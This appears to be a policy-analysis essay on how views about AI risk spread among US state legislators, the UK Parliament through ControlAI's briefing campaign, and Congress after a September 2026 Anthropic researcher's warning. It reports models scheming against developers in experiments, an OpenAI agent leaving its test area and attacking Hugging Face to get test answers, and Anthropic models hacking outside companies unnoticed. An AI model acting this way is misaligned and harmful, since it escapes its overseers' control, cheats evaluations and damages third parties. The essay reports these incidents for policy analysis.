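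In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, Hayden (2026) examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025. Hayden found that the laws dealt with the same concerns, such as transparency, safety, accountability and human control over important decisions, and argued that they reveal what Americans want.

The Colorado law does not seem to have spread to other states. None enacted a similar law in 2025, and Virginia's governor vetoed the closest attempt. The bills that R Street counts are mostly proposals, and one tracker cited by Hayden found that states enacted only 136 of 1,136 AI bills in 2025. Colorado's troubles probably made other states warier, which is also a form of policy diffusion. But because the law never took effect, those states could not learn from it whether such rules reduce discrimination.

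R Street also applies the word "contagion" only to bills it dislikes, though some it favors have spread the same way. It recommends ALEC's model bills and reports approvingly that right-to-compute proposals have moved from Montana to New Hampshire, Ohio, South Dakota and South Carolina.

The case that similar bills reflect consensus is strongest for deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio of real people. Since 2023, 38 states have enacted 82 laws about them, many targeting sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. Legislators of both parties would probably have opposed such images even without a template to copy.

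States agree much less on whether to regulate AI companies. Only 33 of the 276 laws Hayden counted set rules specifically for those who develop or deploy AI, and these came from 12 states. Hayden takes this as a sign that there is no burdensome patchwork, but it also means that most states had not agreed to any such rules. Counting only enacted laws leaves out vetoed bills, and with them much of the disagreement. Grouping laws by subject hides more of it, since Montana's limit on regulation and Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination both count as laws about AI. Hayden concedes that laws also reflect lobbying and may not match voters' exact preferences.

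### Shared words and shared beliefs

If two bills share ten long sentences, somebody who worked on the later one had almost certainly seen the earlier one or a third text that both drew on. This is stronger evidence of contact than speeches or hearings usually provide, but it doesn't show what the sponsor believed, let alone what other members believed when they voted.

A sponsor with one aide and a short session may copy a bill because it already exists. Hansen and colleagues assume that most members support or oppose a bill's general idea and that changes in wording rarely sway them, so many of those who vote for a copied sentence may never have read it. Legislators can also borrow a definition for their own purposes, as Montana did. The choice of template is still some evidence of a sponsor's views, because one who picks the Lawyers' Committee text over ALEC's probably wants stricter rules.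 Twelve bills that share that text are evidence of 12 sponsors' preferences, but they contain only one group of drafters' explanation of why AI is dangerous.

A comparison of texts can just as easily miss a borrowed idea, because a well-staffed legislature can take one from another state and write every sentence afresh. Sometimes one detail reveals the source. The frontier AI bills that California and New York legislators passed in 2025 apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that President Biden had used in a 2023 executive order.

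Bills mostly contain remedies, so they reveal little about which dangers legislators had in mind. Reports by state AI committees reveal more. *Regulating AI* compares 18 of these reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalog of more than 700 risks from 65 research documents. The paper counts how many documents and how many reports mention each kind of risk.

| Risk | Research documents | State committee reports |
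|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Worse performance for some groups of people | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

None of the 18 committees mentioned the danger that most alarmed Congress in September 2026. Their concerns are much closer to those of the Connecticut and Colorado bills, which focus on discrimination and disclosure. Comparing the committees' reports with the repository's documents is somewhat unfair, because those documents are meant to list risks, while some committees had a narrower task, such as studying how state agencies could use AI. The committees' reports also date from 2020 to 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

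The committees may have made the same omission partly because of whom they heard from. Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft, Google and government representatives. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups.

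## Briefings, advisers and company contacts

State committees name the people they hear from, but most other contact between officials and their briefers leaves less of a record. Companies that lobby Congress disclose how much they spend, but not what they tell members privately. British ministers publish their meetings with outside groups, but ordinary members of Parliament (MPs) don't. The most detailed accounts of what briefers tell legislators come from the briefers, who have reasons to make their work look effective.

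### Who does the briefing

In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, says congressional staff keep telling him "my boss wants to do something on AI," with no further instructions from the boss. FAI trains mid-career staff through a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. It also co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

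Other programs, such as the Horizon Fellowship, place experts on emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists with individual members. Outsiders can rarely see what a fellow contributes, because the work goes out under the member's name. Critics say these fellowships too often have links to the technology industry.

Advocacy groups ask for a meeting, make their case and request something, usually public support. Companies do much the same with more money. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $6 million, according to Transformer. These sums cover all the companies' lobbying, so they overstate the amount spent on AI. Anthropic's spending is hard to assign to one side of the debate, since members of both parties first heard some of their most alarming examples from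 the company.

The groups that warn about extinction are much smaller. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, had fewer than 15 staff in early 2026, according to Andrea (2026) of ControlAI. It had little more than one full-time employee covering the US Congress. Four technology companies had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, by one advocate's count.

lgonza and a co-author, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, used British disclosures to count at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI between October 2024 and December 2025. The science and technology department held 314 of them, about five a week. Industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, while everyone outside industry had 28 combined. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across all departments.

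The two writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, but anyone can check these figures because the government publishes the records. The writers concede that the two sets of meetings are not directly comparable. Companies concentrate on government ministers, while ControlAI concentrates on MPs and members of the House of Lords (peers), whose meetings nobody has to disclose.

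### The office that Congress closed

In 1972 Congress created its own advisory body on complex technologies, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Committee heads requested reports, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The requesting committee received the full report, and every member could read a summary. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years, ranging from quick reactions to studies that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Congress abolished it in the 1990s, when Newt Gingrich was pushing for smaller government.

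The OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent slightly more than that on lobbying in 2025. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's who has argued for rebuilding the office, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, took over part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 2019 it set up a technology assessment team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Germany kept its parliamentary equivalent of the OTA, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT came out.

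A revived OTA would also be a shared briefer, so members of both parties would repeat its mistakes along with its findings. Its advantage would be reliability. If ten officials repeat a source that is right 90 percent of the time, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9, compared with 7/3 for a source that is right 70 percent of the time. The OTA's balanced board would also make it harder for either party to dismiss a report as the other side's work.

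### ControlAI in the UK Parliament

The best documented attempt to spread one view of AI among legislators took place in Britain, and its leader, García Martínez, wrote most of the documentation. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. About 42 percent of the sample were MPs, 35 percent were peers, and 22 percent were members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

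ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament and wrote to members cold. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the resulting meetings, which lasted about 45 minutes. The briefers handed over a one-sentence statement from 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and let the parliamentarian read the signatures. They did not open by asserting that AI might kill everyone, because the listener would ask how, and a policy adviser lacked the standing to answer convincingly. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some parliamentarians remarked on seeing Bill Gates's name.

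The briefers then explained why the signatories were worried. Engineers do not write modern AI systems line by line, and even experts understand little of what happens inside them. Companies are building systems that act on their own, and in experiments some models have schemed against their developers. Bridges, medicines and aircraft must pass safety tests before the public uses them, so the briefers asked why AI should be different. They brought newspaper cuttings, which parliamentarians often asked to keep, and polling in which 87 percent of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

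García Martínez chose arguments that a parliamentarian could repeat to constituents and colleagues, and kept about 80 percent of the pitch the same from meeting to meeting. If listeners later made similar arguments, this would be one reason.

Members mostly wanted to ask basic questions. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI and had used chatbots for little more than help with a speech. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any dangerous project, saying, "That is what boards are for!" Another interrupted to ask what a single member could do about any of this. After that, García Martínez brought up the practical steps earlier in conversations.

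At the end, the briefers asked for an introduction to a colleague and a signature on a three-sentence statement. Its signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, say that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security," and ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. Staff and MPs who saw a draft warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction."

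By May 5, 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, after more than 160 meetings. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The names are public, but the number of meetings and the share that succeeded come from ControlAI alone.

### How fast was it?

lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight other British ones and concluded that its recruitment was at or near the top. This is the only such comparison, and it isn't independent. The writers' group collaborates with ControlAI, they took their figures from ControlAI's website, annual report and staff, and they let ControlAI comment on the draft. They disclose all of this, and they also recommend that donors give ControlAI more money.

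Their ranking depends on counting peers and devolved members. Several of the eight campaigns counted something else entirely, such as voters, local councillors or members of an informal group. For the campaigns that recruited MPs to a specific public position, the figures in the comparison allow a narrower test:

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | MPs gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, for binding rules on advanced AI | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | about 35 |
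| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | about 118 |

Among MPs, ControlAI recruited about as fast as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. The 16 months run from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first requests for signatures to September. Counting from September lowers ControlAI's rate to about 28 MPs a year.

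The campaigns that recruited faster than ControlAI had advantages. Before the People's Pledge began, a poll had found 61 percent of the public in favor of a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed the pledge within ten days. The Big Ask had 100 allied organizations and about 200,000 letter writers, and the MPs who backed it signed a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. When ControlAI started, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement about extinction from AI. ControlAI did well for a group with about three people recruiting in Parliament and no public movement behind them.

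### Did the briefings persuade anyone?

ControlAI reports that about 48.5 percent of politicians who had not already backed the campaign did so after a meeting. This rate could occur without much persuasion.

Some members who accepted a meeting may already have agreed. Writing to everyone rather than only to known sympathizers reduces this problem, and most of the members had never thought much about AI. But a member who knows nothing about the technology can still be inclined to agree. García Martínez noticed that meetings went differently with people who had worked on environmental problems or had a child in the technology business, and such people may also be more likely to accept a meeting.

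The campaign's own numbers are weak evidence that some signatories already agreed with it. If 48.5 percent of 160 meetings produced a signature, meetings account for about 78 of the 125 signatures. The other 47 or so members signed by email, on the way into the meeting or in some other way that did not depend on hearing the full briefing. Perhaps five to ten of them signed because of constituents' emails, more than 10,000 of which came from ControlAI's supporters. Many of the rest apparently needed little persuading. Only members' answers before the meeting could show how many of the 78 also needed little persuading.

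Signing the statement also takes little effort, and its wording commits a member to less than it seems to. The first sentence accurately reports what other people have said, so a member could accept it while thinking the risk of extinction is remote. The last asks the government to keep a promise, which a Labour MP could support out of party loyalty. Only the middle sentence commits the signatory to a view about superintelligence, and it mentions security instead of extinction. On the other hand, García Martínez says early supporters saw a real risk in taking a stance, and the people who predicted that nobody would sign knew Parliament well.

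Fewer legislators agreed to more demanding requests, but some did. In March 2026, 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, co-sponsored an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centers and AI systems to shut down in an emergency. That is about a quarter as many MPs as had signed the statement by May. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to ban superintelligence, a much stronger demand than the statement's. If most of them had signed the statement earlier, signing it led to support for stronger measures.

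Seeing colleagues' names may have led others to add their own. According to García Martínez, the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, and the next 30 or 40 joined steadily as briefings continued. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, who found it easier to join people they trusted. ControlAI had planned on support spreading through existing networks once enough people knew about the issue. This pattern resembles what Zelizer found among officemates in an American state legislature.

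The success rate is consistent with this too. By May 2025, about one in three of the first 70 or so parliamentarians had signed. For the overall rate to reach 48.5 percent over 160 meetings, roughly six in ten of the later ones must have signed, or some of the early ones signed later. But the briefers also had more practice by then, and AI was in the news more. García Martínez mentions the spread of sexualized deepfakes as one reason members became interested.

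Signatures did not keep accelerating, however, as they would have in a cascade through Parliament. ControlAI passed 100 supporters in December 2025, about a year after the campaign got going, or around eight a month. It had more than 110 by the end of January and 125 in early May, or about five a month. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the figure as "more than 125." ControlAI may have run short of persuadable members, or it may have moved its small staff to work on the amendment, the bill and other countries.

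Persuasion, prior sympathy and imitation probably all contributed. The campaign's best evidence of persuasion is that members who had barely heard of the subject later spoke and legislated on it, which is harder to do just because a colleague has backed the campaign.

### From signatures to a bill

On January 8, 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax opened a House of Lords debate by asking ministers to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction," according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. He feared there might be only five years to do so. In a second debate on January 29, one speaker repeated a point Baroness Harding had made three days earlier about the committee whose rules on embryo research set a global standard before the science had caught up. The transcript on Parallel Parliament shows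 that the speaker credited Harding by name, which is unusually clear evidence of an argument about AI passing from one legislator to another.

Five days later, Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong, a government whip, answered for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament). Most of the briefed members had not heard of this forecast a year before. Like the briefers, Leong credited it to experts.

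lgonza and the co-author say that ControlAI "spearheaded" both debates. Its influence is easier to trace in the case of Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who drafted the shutdown amendment with ControlAI's help. ControlAI's statement contrasts specialized AI, which advances "science and medicine," with superintelligence, and its briefers liked to say that companies were building agents as well as tools. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Sobel wrote that Britain needed AI "we can leverage as tools" and that companies were aiming at something else. Introducing a bill in September 2026, Sobel praised AI's benefits for "science, medicine and the UK's prosperity" and then said that superintelligence would not be "a tool that we can leverage" but something with an existence of its own.

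ControlAI also wrote the bill. It is a model bill, and ControlAI is openly acknowledged as its only source. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported the text the day before Sobel presented the bill, and ControlAI's copy is titled *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain, create criminal offenses, restrict the work that leads up to superintelligence, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, its definition of superintelligence covers systems able to damage national security by getting around or disabling the human authorities responsible for it.

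Sanders and Casar had announced their proposed American ban five days earlier, but their definition depends on whether a system matches human performance. ControlAI has said that it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Since the two proposals came within a week of each other but use different definitions, their sponsors probably shared the idea of a ban but not the wording.

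Private members' bills, which individual legislators introduce without government backing, rarely become law. Sobel introduced one using a procedure that gives an MP a few minutes to argue for it, and announced it in an article as a way to make the government face the threat. Three days later, ControlAI published the letter from more than 70 MPs and peers to Andy Burnham, the prime minister. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Serving ministers are bound to the government's position, so only people who hold no government post can sign a letter like this. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's next stage for November 13.

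Others took up the demand that autumn. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to use a Commons debate on October 26 to call for an international agreement and restrictions on superintelligence, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026).

By then there were reasons to worry about AI besides ControlAI's warnings. Berger, who was leading the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed in July about an OpenAI agent that had left its test area and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Her aims also went beyond ControlAI's. She wanted large investment in Britain's own AI as well as recognition of superintelligence as a threat.

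### Two leaders and their sources

Researchers can occasionally trace a senior official's stated view back to its source. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24, 2023. The joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats." Two days later Sunak met the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023). In his October speech, Sunak raised the possibility of humans losing control of AI and quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed.

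The sequence of events makes it likely that the meeting mattered, but doesn't show who raised existential threats there. The government was interested in AI before the meeting, and already had a £100 million taskforce and an official paper proposing light regulation. The meeting's clearest effect may have been to show the prime minister that the people building the technology were willing to raise such threats with him directly.

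The sources behind a claim by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, are better documented. On May 20, 2025, she told a budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and "now we expect this to happen already next year." The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the remark. About three months later the Commission answered that it had drawn on its own services' professional knowledge and on scientific literature, and named four people: Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

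The ICCL charged that Ursula von der Leyen's comments on superintelligence relied on marketing by companies that profit from high expectations. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025), which reported the charge, mentioned only three executives as her sources. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) also listed Bengio, a university scientist and a leading critic of the race to build such systems. Even so, three of the four sources had a financial interest, which makes them a poor sample. More than 70 scientists asked her to withdraw the remark, and the number passed 200 within days.

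The list may not show where the remark came from. The ICCL noticed that the Commission's answer contained a link with an address associated with ChatGPT, and complained to the European Ombudsman. If an official asked a chatbot to find support for the remark after the president had made it, the four names are a justification assembled afterward. Document requests show the reasons an institution is prepared to give, which is more than a speech shows, but they may not show what officials privately thought.

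The Commission softened the remark without withdrawing it. A spokesperson told RTÉ (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*) that it was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. That weaker claim has held up well. Forecasts from people with a stake in the subject can be right, but officials who use them should check them with someone else.

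The same 2023 sentence about extinction recurs in these cases. Sunak quoted it, von der Leyen repeated it in September 2023, and ControlAI put a summary of it at the top of the statement that 125 parliamentarians signed. Hundreds of experts signed the original sentence, but these later uses are mostly repetitions of it, not separate warnings.

### Capture, or a need for briefers

Critics call the result capture, meaning that officials come to serve the interests of those who inform them. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes the boldest version of this argument. American and European documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse as a danger, but within months of the 2023 statements, the Commission's president was warning of extinction. AlgorithmWatch argues that talk of distant catastrophe suited the companies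 because it drew policymakers' attention away from harms AI was already causing.

*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) supports the argument with more than timing, tracing company forecasts into EU spending and strategy. In its AI Continent plan, the Commission expects the next models to bring a leap toward AGI. A related strategy tells organizations to consider AI first when they make policy, and the EU wants to triple its data center capacity in five to seven years. Independent advisers may not correct for the companies' influence. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the ICCL warned the Commission that AI companies had invested heavily in universities and could influence regulators through the academics they fund.

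AI companies can shape officials' views without bribery or bad faith. They employ most of the people who understand the systems, hold most of the meetings with ministers, and fund some of the researchers whom officials consult to check the companies' claims. Officials without their own experts cannot tell what a briefer has left out. Even ControlAI, which wants to criminalise the companies' main goal, persuades legislators by showing them the signatures of the companies' chief executives.

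That last point also counts against AlgorithmWatch's suggestion that warnings of extinction are an industry strategy, because those warnings now support bills with prison terms for building superintelligence. According to García Martínez, companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million in the 2026 American elections against politicians they saw as insufficiently supportive of AI. Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and some employees gave up valuable shares to do the same. The industry's interest explains much better why von der Leyen heard that AI was about to match human reasoning, since forecasts like that help sell chips.

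Meeting counts don't establish capture either. The British government rejected Sobel's ban after hundreds of meetings with industry, but its growth plans relied on AI, so it might have rejected the ban anyway. Showing capture would require evidence that an official changed course because of company contact, and neither the Sunak nor the von der Leyen record provides it.

Defenders of briefings point out how little officials know. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who in 2025 met a congressional office director who needed material explaining what a data center was. The advocate also met several offices that wrongly believed whistleblower law already covered AI developers. Without briefers, such offices would remain uninformed, and cutting off companies would also deprive officials of information that nobody else has. For example, OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agent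 was outside the test area, and outsiders could learn details of what had happened inside only from OpenAI.

Officials could reasonably respond by hearing from more people with different interests. Lord McNally, who sits on the Lords committee that covers digital policy, told colleagues in June 2026 that their briefings "seemed to come from two directions," one of which was the technology sector (Parallel Parliament). A member who hears both sides can at least compare them. Kosar wants someone to tell legislators "what they're not being told," which neither side has much reason to do.

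Britain has exempted its AI Security Institute from civil service pay limits so that the government can employ people who test AI models first-hand. Congress could do something similar at any time, because it sets the budgets of its own support agencies. Kosar says it hasn't because voters think Congress is already overstaffed, and few members want to argue with them.

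## September 2026: a warning and the response in Congress

Dozens of members of the US Congress called for action on AI within three days of a post on X, whereas ControlAI needed about 16 months to collect 125 signatures from British legislators.

The post followed several security incidents that summer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a hacking test, according to Semafor. On August 10 Representative Greg Casar led 21 members of Congress in demanding details from Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked outside companies without Anthropic's knowledge, according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026), from his office. By then, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a July letter asking the US government to help "deliberately pace"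 AI development.

In early September, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders said that AI was entering a frightening phase that might escape control, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). One day before the post that alarmed Congress, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cautioned that the world was not ready and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

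### From the post to the recess

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he had left Anthropic after four months there and a few years at OpenAI. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends, and that executives and senior researchers softened this in public but admitted their fear privately. *The Wall Street Journal*, which had interviewed him, published a story alongside the post.

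Current employees backed him that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that senior staff were generally more worried than junior staff. The post had more than 70 million views by Wednesday evening, according to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). It later passed 150 million.

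Members began to respond on Wednesday, although the House was in recess. Sanders repeated his plan to ban superintelligence, and Casar called for hearings. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines," SiliconANGLE reported. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack.

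By Thursday the list included Patty Murray, the Senate's top Democrat on spending, and Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly, two Democratic senators often mentioned as presidential candidates. Rozen, reporting for Reuters, judged the reaction broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff. President Trump said the same day that he was not concerned, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). On Friday Solender counted dozens of members who had called for urgent action, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans. Even if there were 80 of them, about 85 percent of Congress had not made such a call.

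Over the weekend the heads of the leading AI companies appeared to agree that the government should regulate them. Gold and Wu (2026) pointed out in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Congress had no such agreement. On Monday, September 14, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX." On Tuesday Hawley and Blumenthal asked Senate leaders for a vote on their bill. On Wednesday Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, to pass a bill requiring AI companies to keep a "kill switch." In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) quoted Kennedy as saying that any other AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections.

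The House's last scheduled day before the elections was Thursday, September 17. House leaders had canceled the last two weeks of September on September 3, five days before Coxon's post, according to The Pulse of NH's *Speaker Johnson, in reversal, cancels House votes* (2026). They did not do so to avoid AI. Thomas Massie, a Republican, accused Speaker Mike Johnson of canceling the weeks to block a vote on releasing files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as The New Republic's *After 5-Week Vacation, House Suddenly Takes Off the Rest of September* reported. Some House Democrats later asked Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson gave no sign that he would.

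### Proposals that were already waiting

Members named many remedies that week, and most of them were older than Coxon's warning.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing of advanced AI, including for loss of control | Hawley and Blumenthal | Fall 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act: public safety plans, audits, and a three-year block on state laws about AI development | Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican | Draft released in June 2026 |
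| Kill switch for powerful models | Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican | July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack |
| Senate bill on catastrophic risks | Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, with Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz | Under way by late July |
| Ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Sanders and Casar | September 3 |
| Certification of new models, liability, criminal penalties and a new agency | Ro Khanna, a Democrat | The week of Coxon's post |
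| Special session on AI | Luna | September 9 |
| Bipartisan select committee on AI | Ruben Gallego, a Democrat | The week of Coxon's post |

The Senate bill was already in progress when Coxon resigned, and his post only made it more urgent. Thune, the Senate majority leader, had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while," and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, also described it as under way. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites Gold's report but mistakenly says that the resignation largely motivated the bill.

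The first members reporters quoted already had bills to promote. Sanders, Casar, Trahan and Lieu had proposed rules before September 8. Hawley had said "There needs to be legislation on this" months earlier, after Anthropic announced its restricted Mythos model, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). For these members, the post was mainly a chance to repeat a position. Reporters tend to quote legislators who are known for a subject, though, so the first members quoted may not have been the first to speak. Rozen wrote that the reaction drew in lawmakers who seldom engage forcefully in debates on AI, but did not say which of those listed were new to it.

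### The doubters

The committee's senior Democrat who told Solender that Coxon was wrong said that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility, but still thought Congress needed to understand AI better. Discounting extreme predictions is reasonable for someone who hears from dozens of advocates a week, because most forecasts of disaster that reach a congressional office are exaggerated, but it works badly for a danger that would happen only once. Experts disagreed too. The AI researcher Gary Marcus considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

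Several Republicans suspected the companies' motives. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, had long accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture," meaning rules that would protect it from competitors. After Coxon's post, Sacks demanded that Anthropic halt its planned stock market listing until the claims had been investigated. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. Trump and Sacks cannot both be right, because rules that protected the companies would not bankrupt them. If strict rules would ruin the companies, asking for them is a sign of sincerity.

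Coxon gives little reason for this suspicion. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but warning that AI companies may kill everyone is unlikely to raise their value. The companies' lobbying deserves more suspicion. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote on Wednesday that "the AI policy window is open, for now" and that the company intended to use it. Gold and Wu reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that they would let the industry police itself. Mistrust of at least one company therefore extended well beyond Republicans.

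Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed the alarm as a "doom loop" and described Coxon's message as familiar fears collected in "one well-written tweet." The fears were indeed familiar, though Michael's department was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic.

Johnson thought the industry's talk of extinction was overstated. He said companies that wanted to slow down should do so themselves, because "they can self-police, they can self-regulate," whereas a government moratorium would give China the lead. Coxon in effect replied that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Marks explained that developers carry on partly because they expect less responsible rivals to go ahead without them. A company that stops alone loses its position without removing the danger, so its failure to stop does not prove that it is bluffing. Johnson's concern about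 China is the same problem between countries, which is why Coxon wanted an agreement between governments.

Other leaders wanted some action but did not expect it soon. Thune said "we'll see" whether the Senate bill "gets any traction." Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write its own rules first, some of which Congress could then put into law. Several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In August, however, the White House had shared a voluntary security framework with some companies, and Johnson said that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to a meeting.

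Disagreement among those who wanted a law also slowed legislation. Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked the FRONTIER Act's block on state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted independent testing and opposed overriding the states with a weak federal standard. Congress's inaction in September is therefore poor evidence that members thought the danger wasn't real.

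### New evidence or a new messenger

Coxon's post contained no test result, document or incident that Congress could not have read about before. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and he pointed to the summer's hacking incidents as signs of danger. For years, insiders had debated the odds he and his colleagues discussed, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the public as discovering the argument that week.

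He did give some evidence that the warnings were sincere. Skeptics had long said that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, as Fortune (2026) noted. That explanation is less likely when a researcher gives up money to say the same thing, and when current employees agree in public though they could have kept quiet. But the warners could believe what they say and still be wrong.

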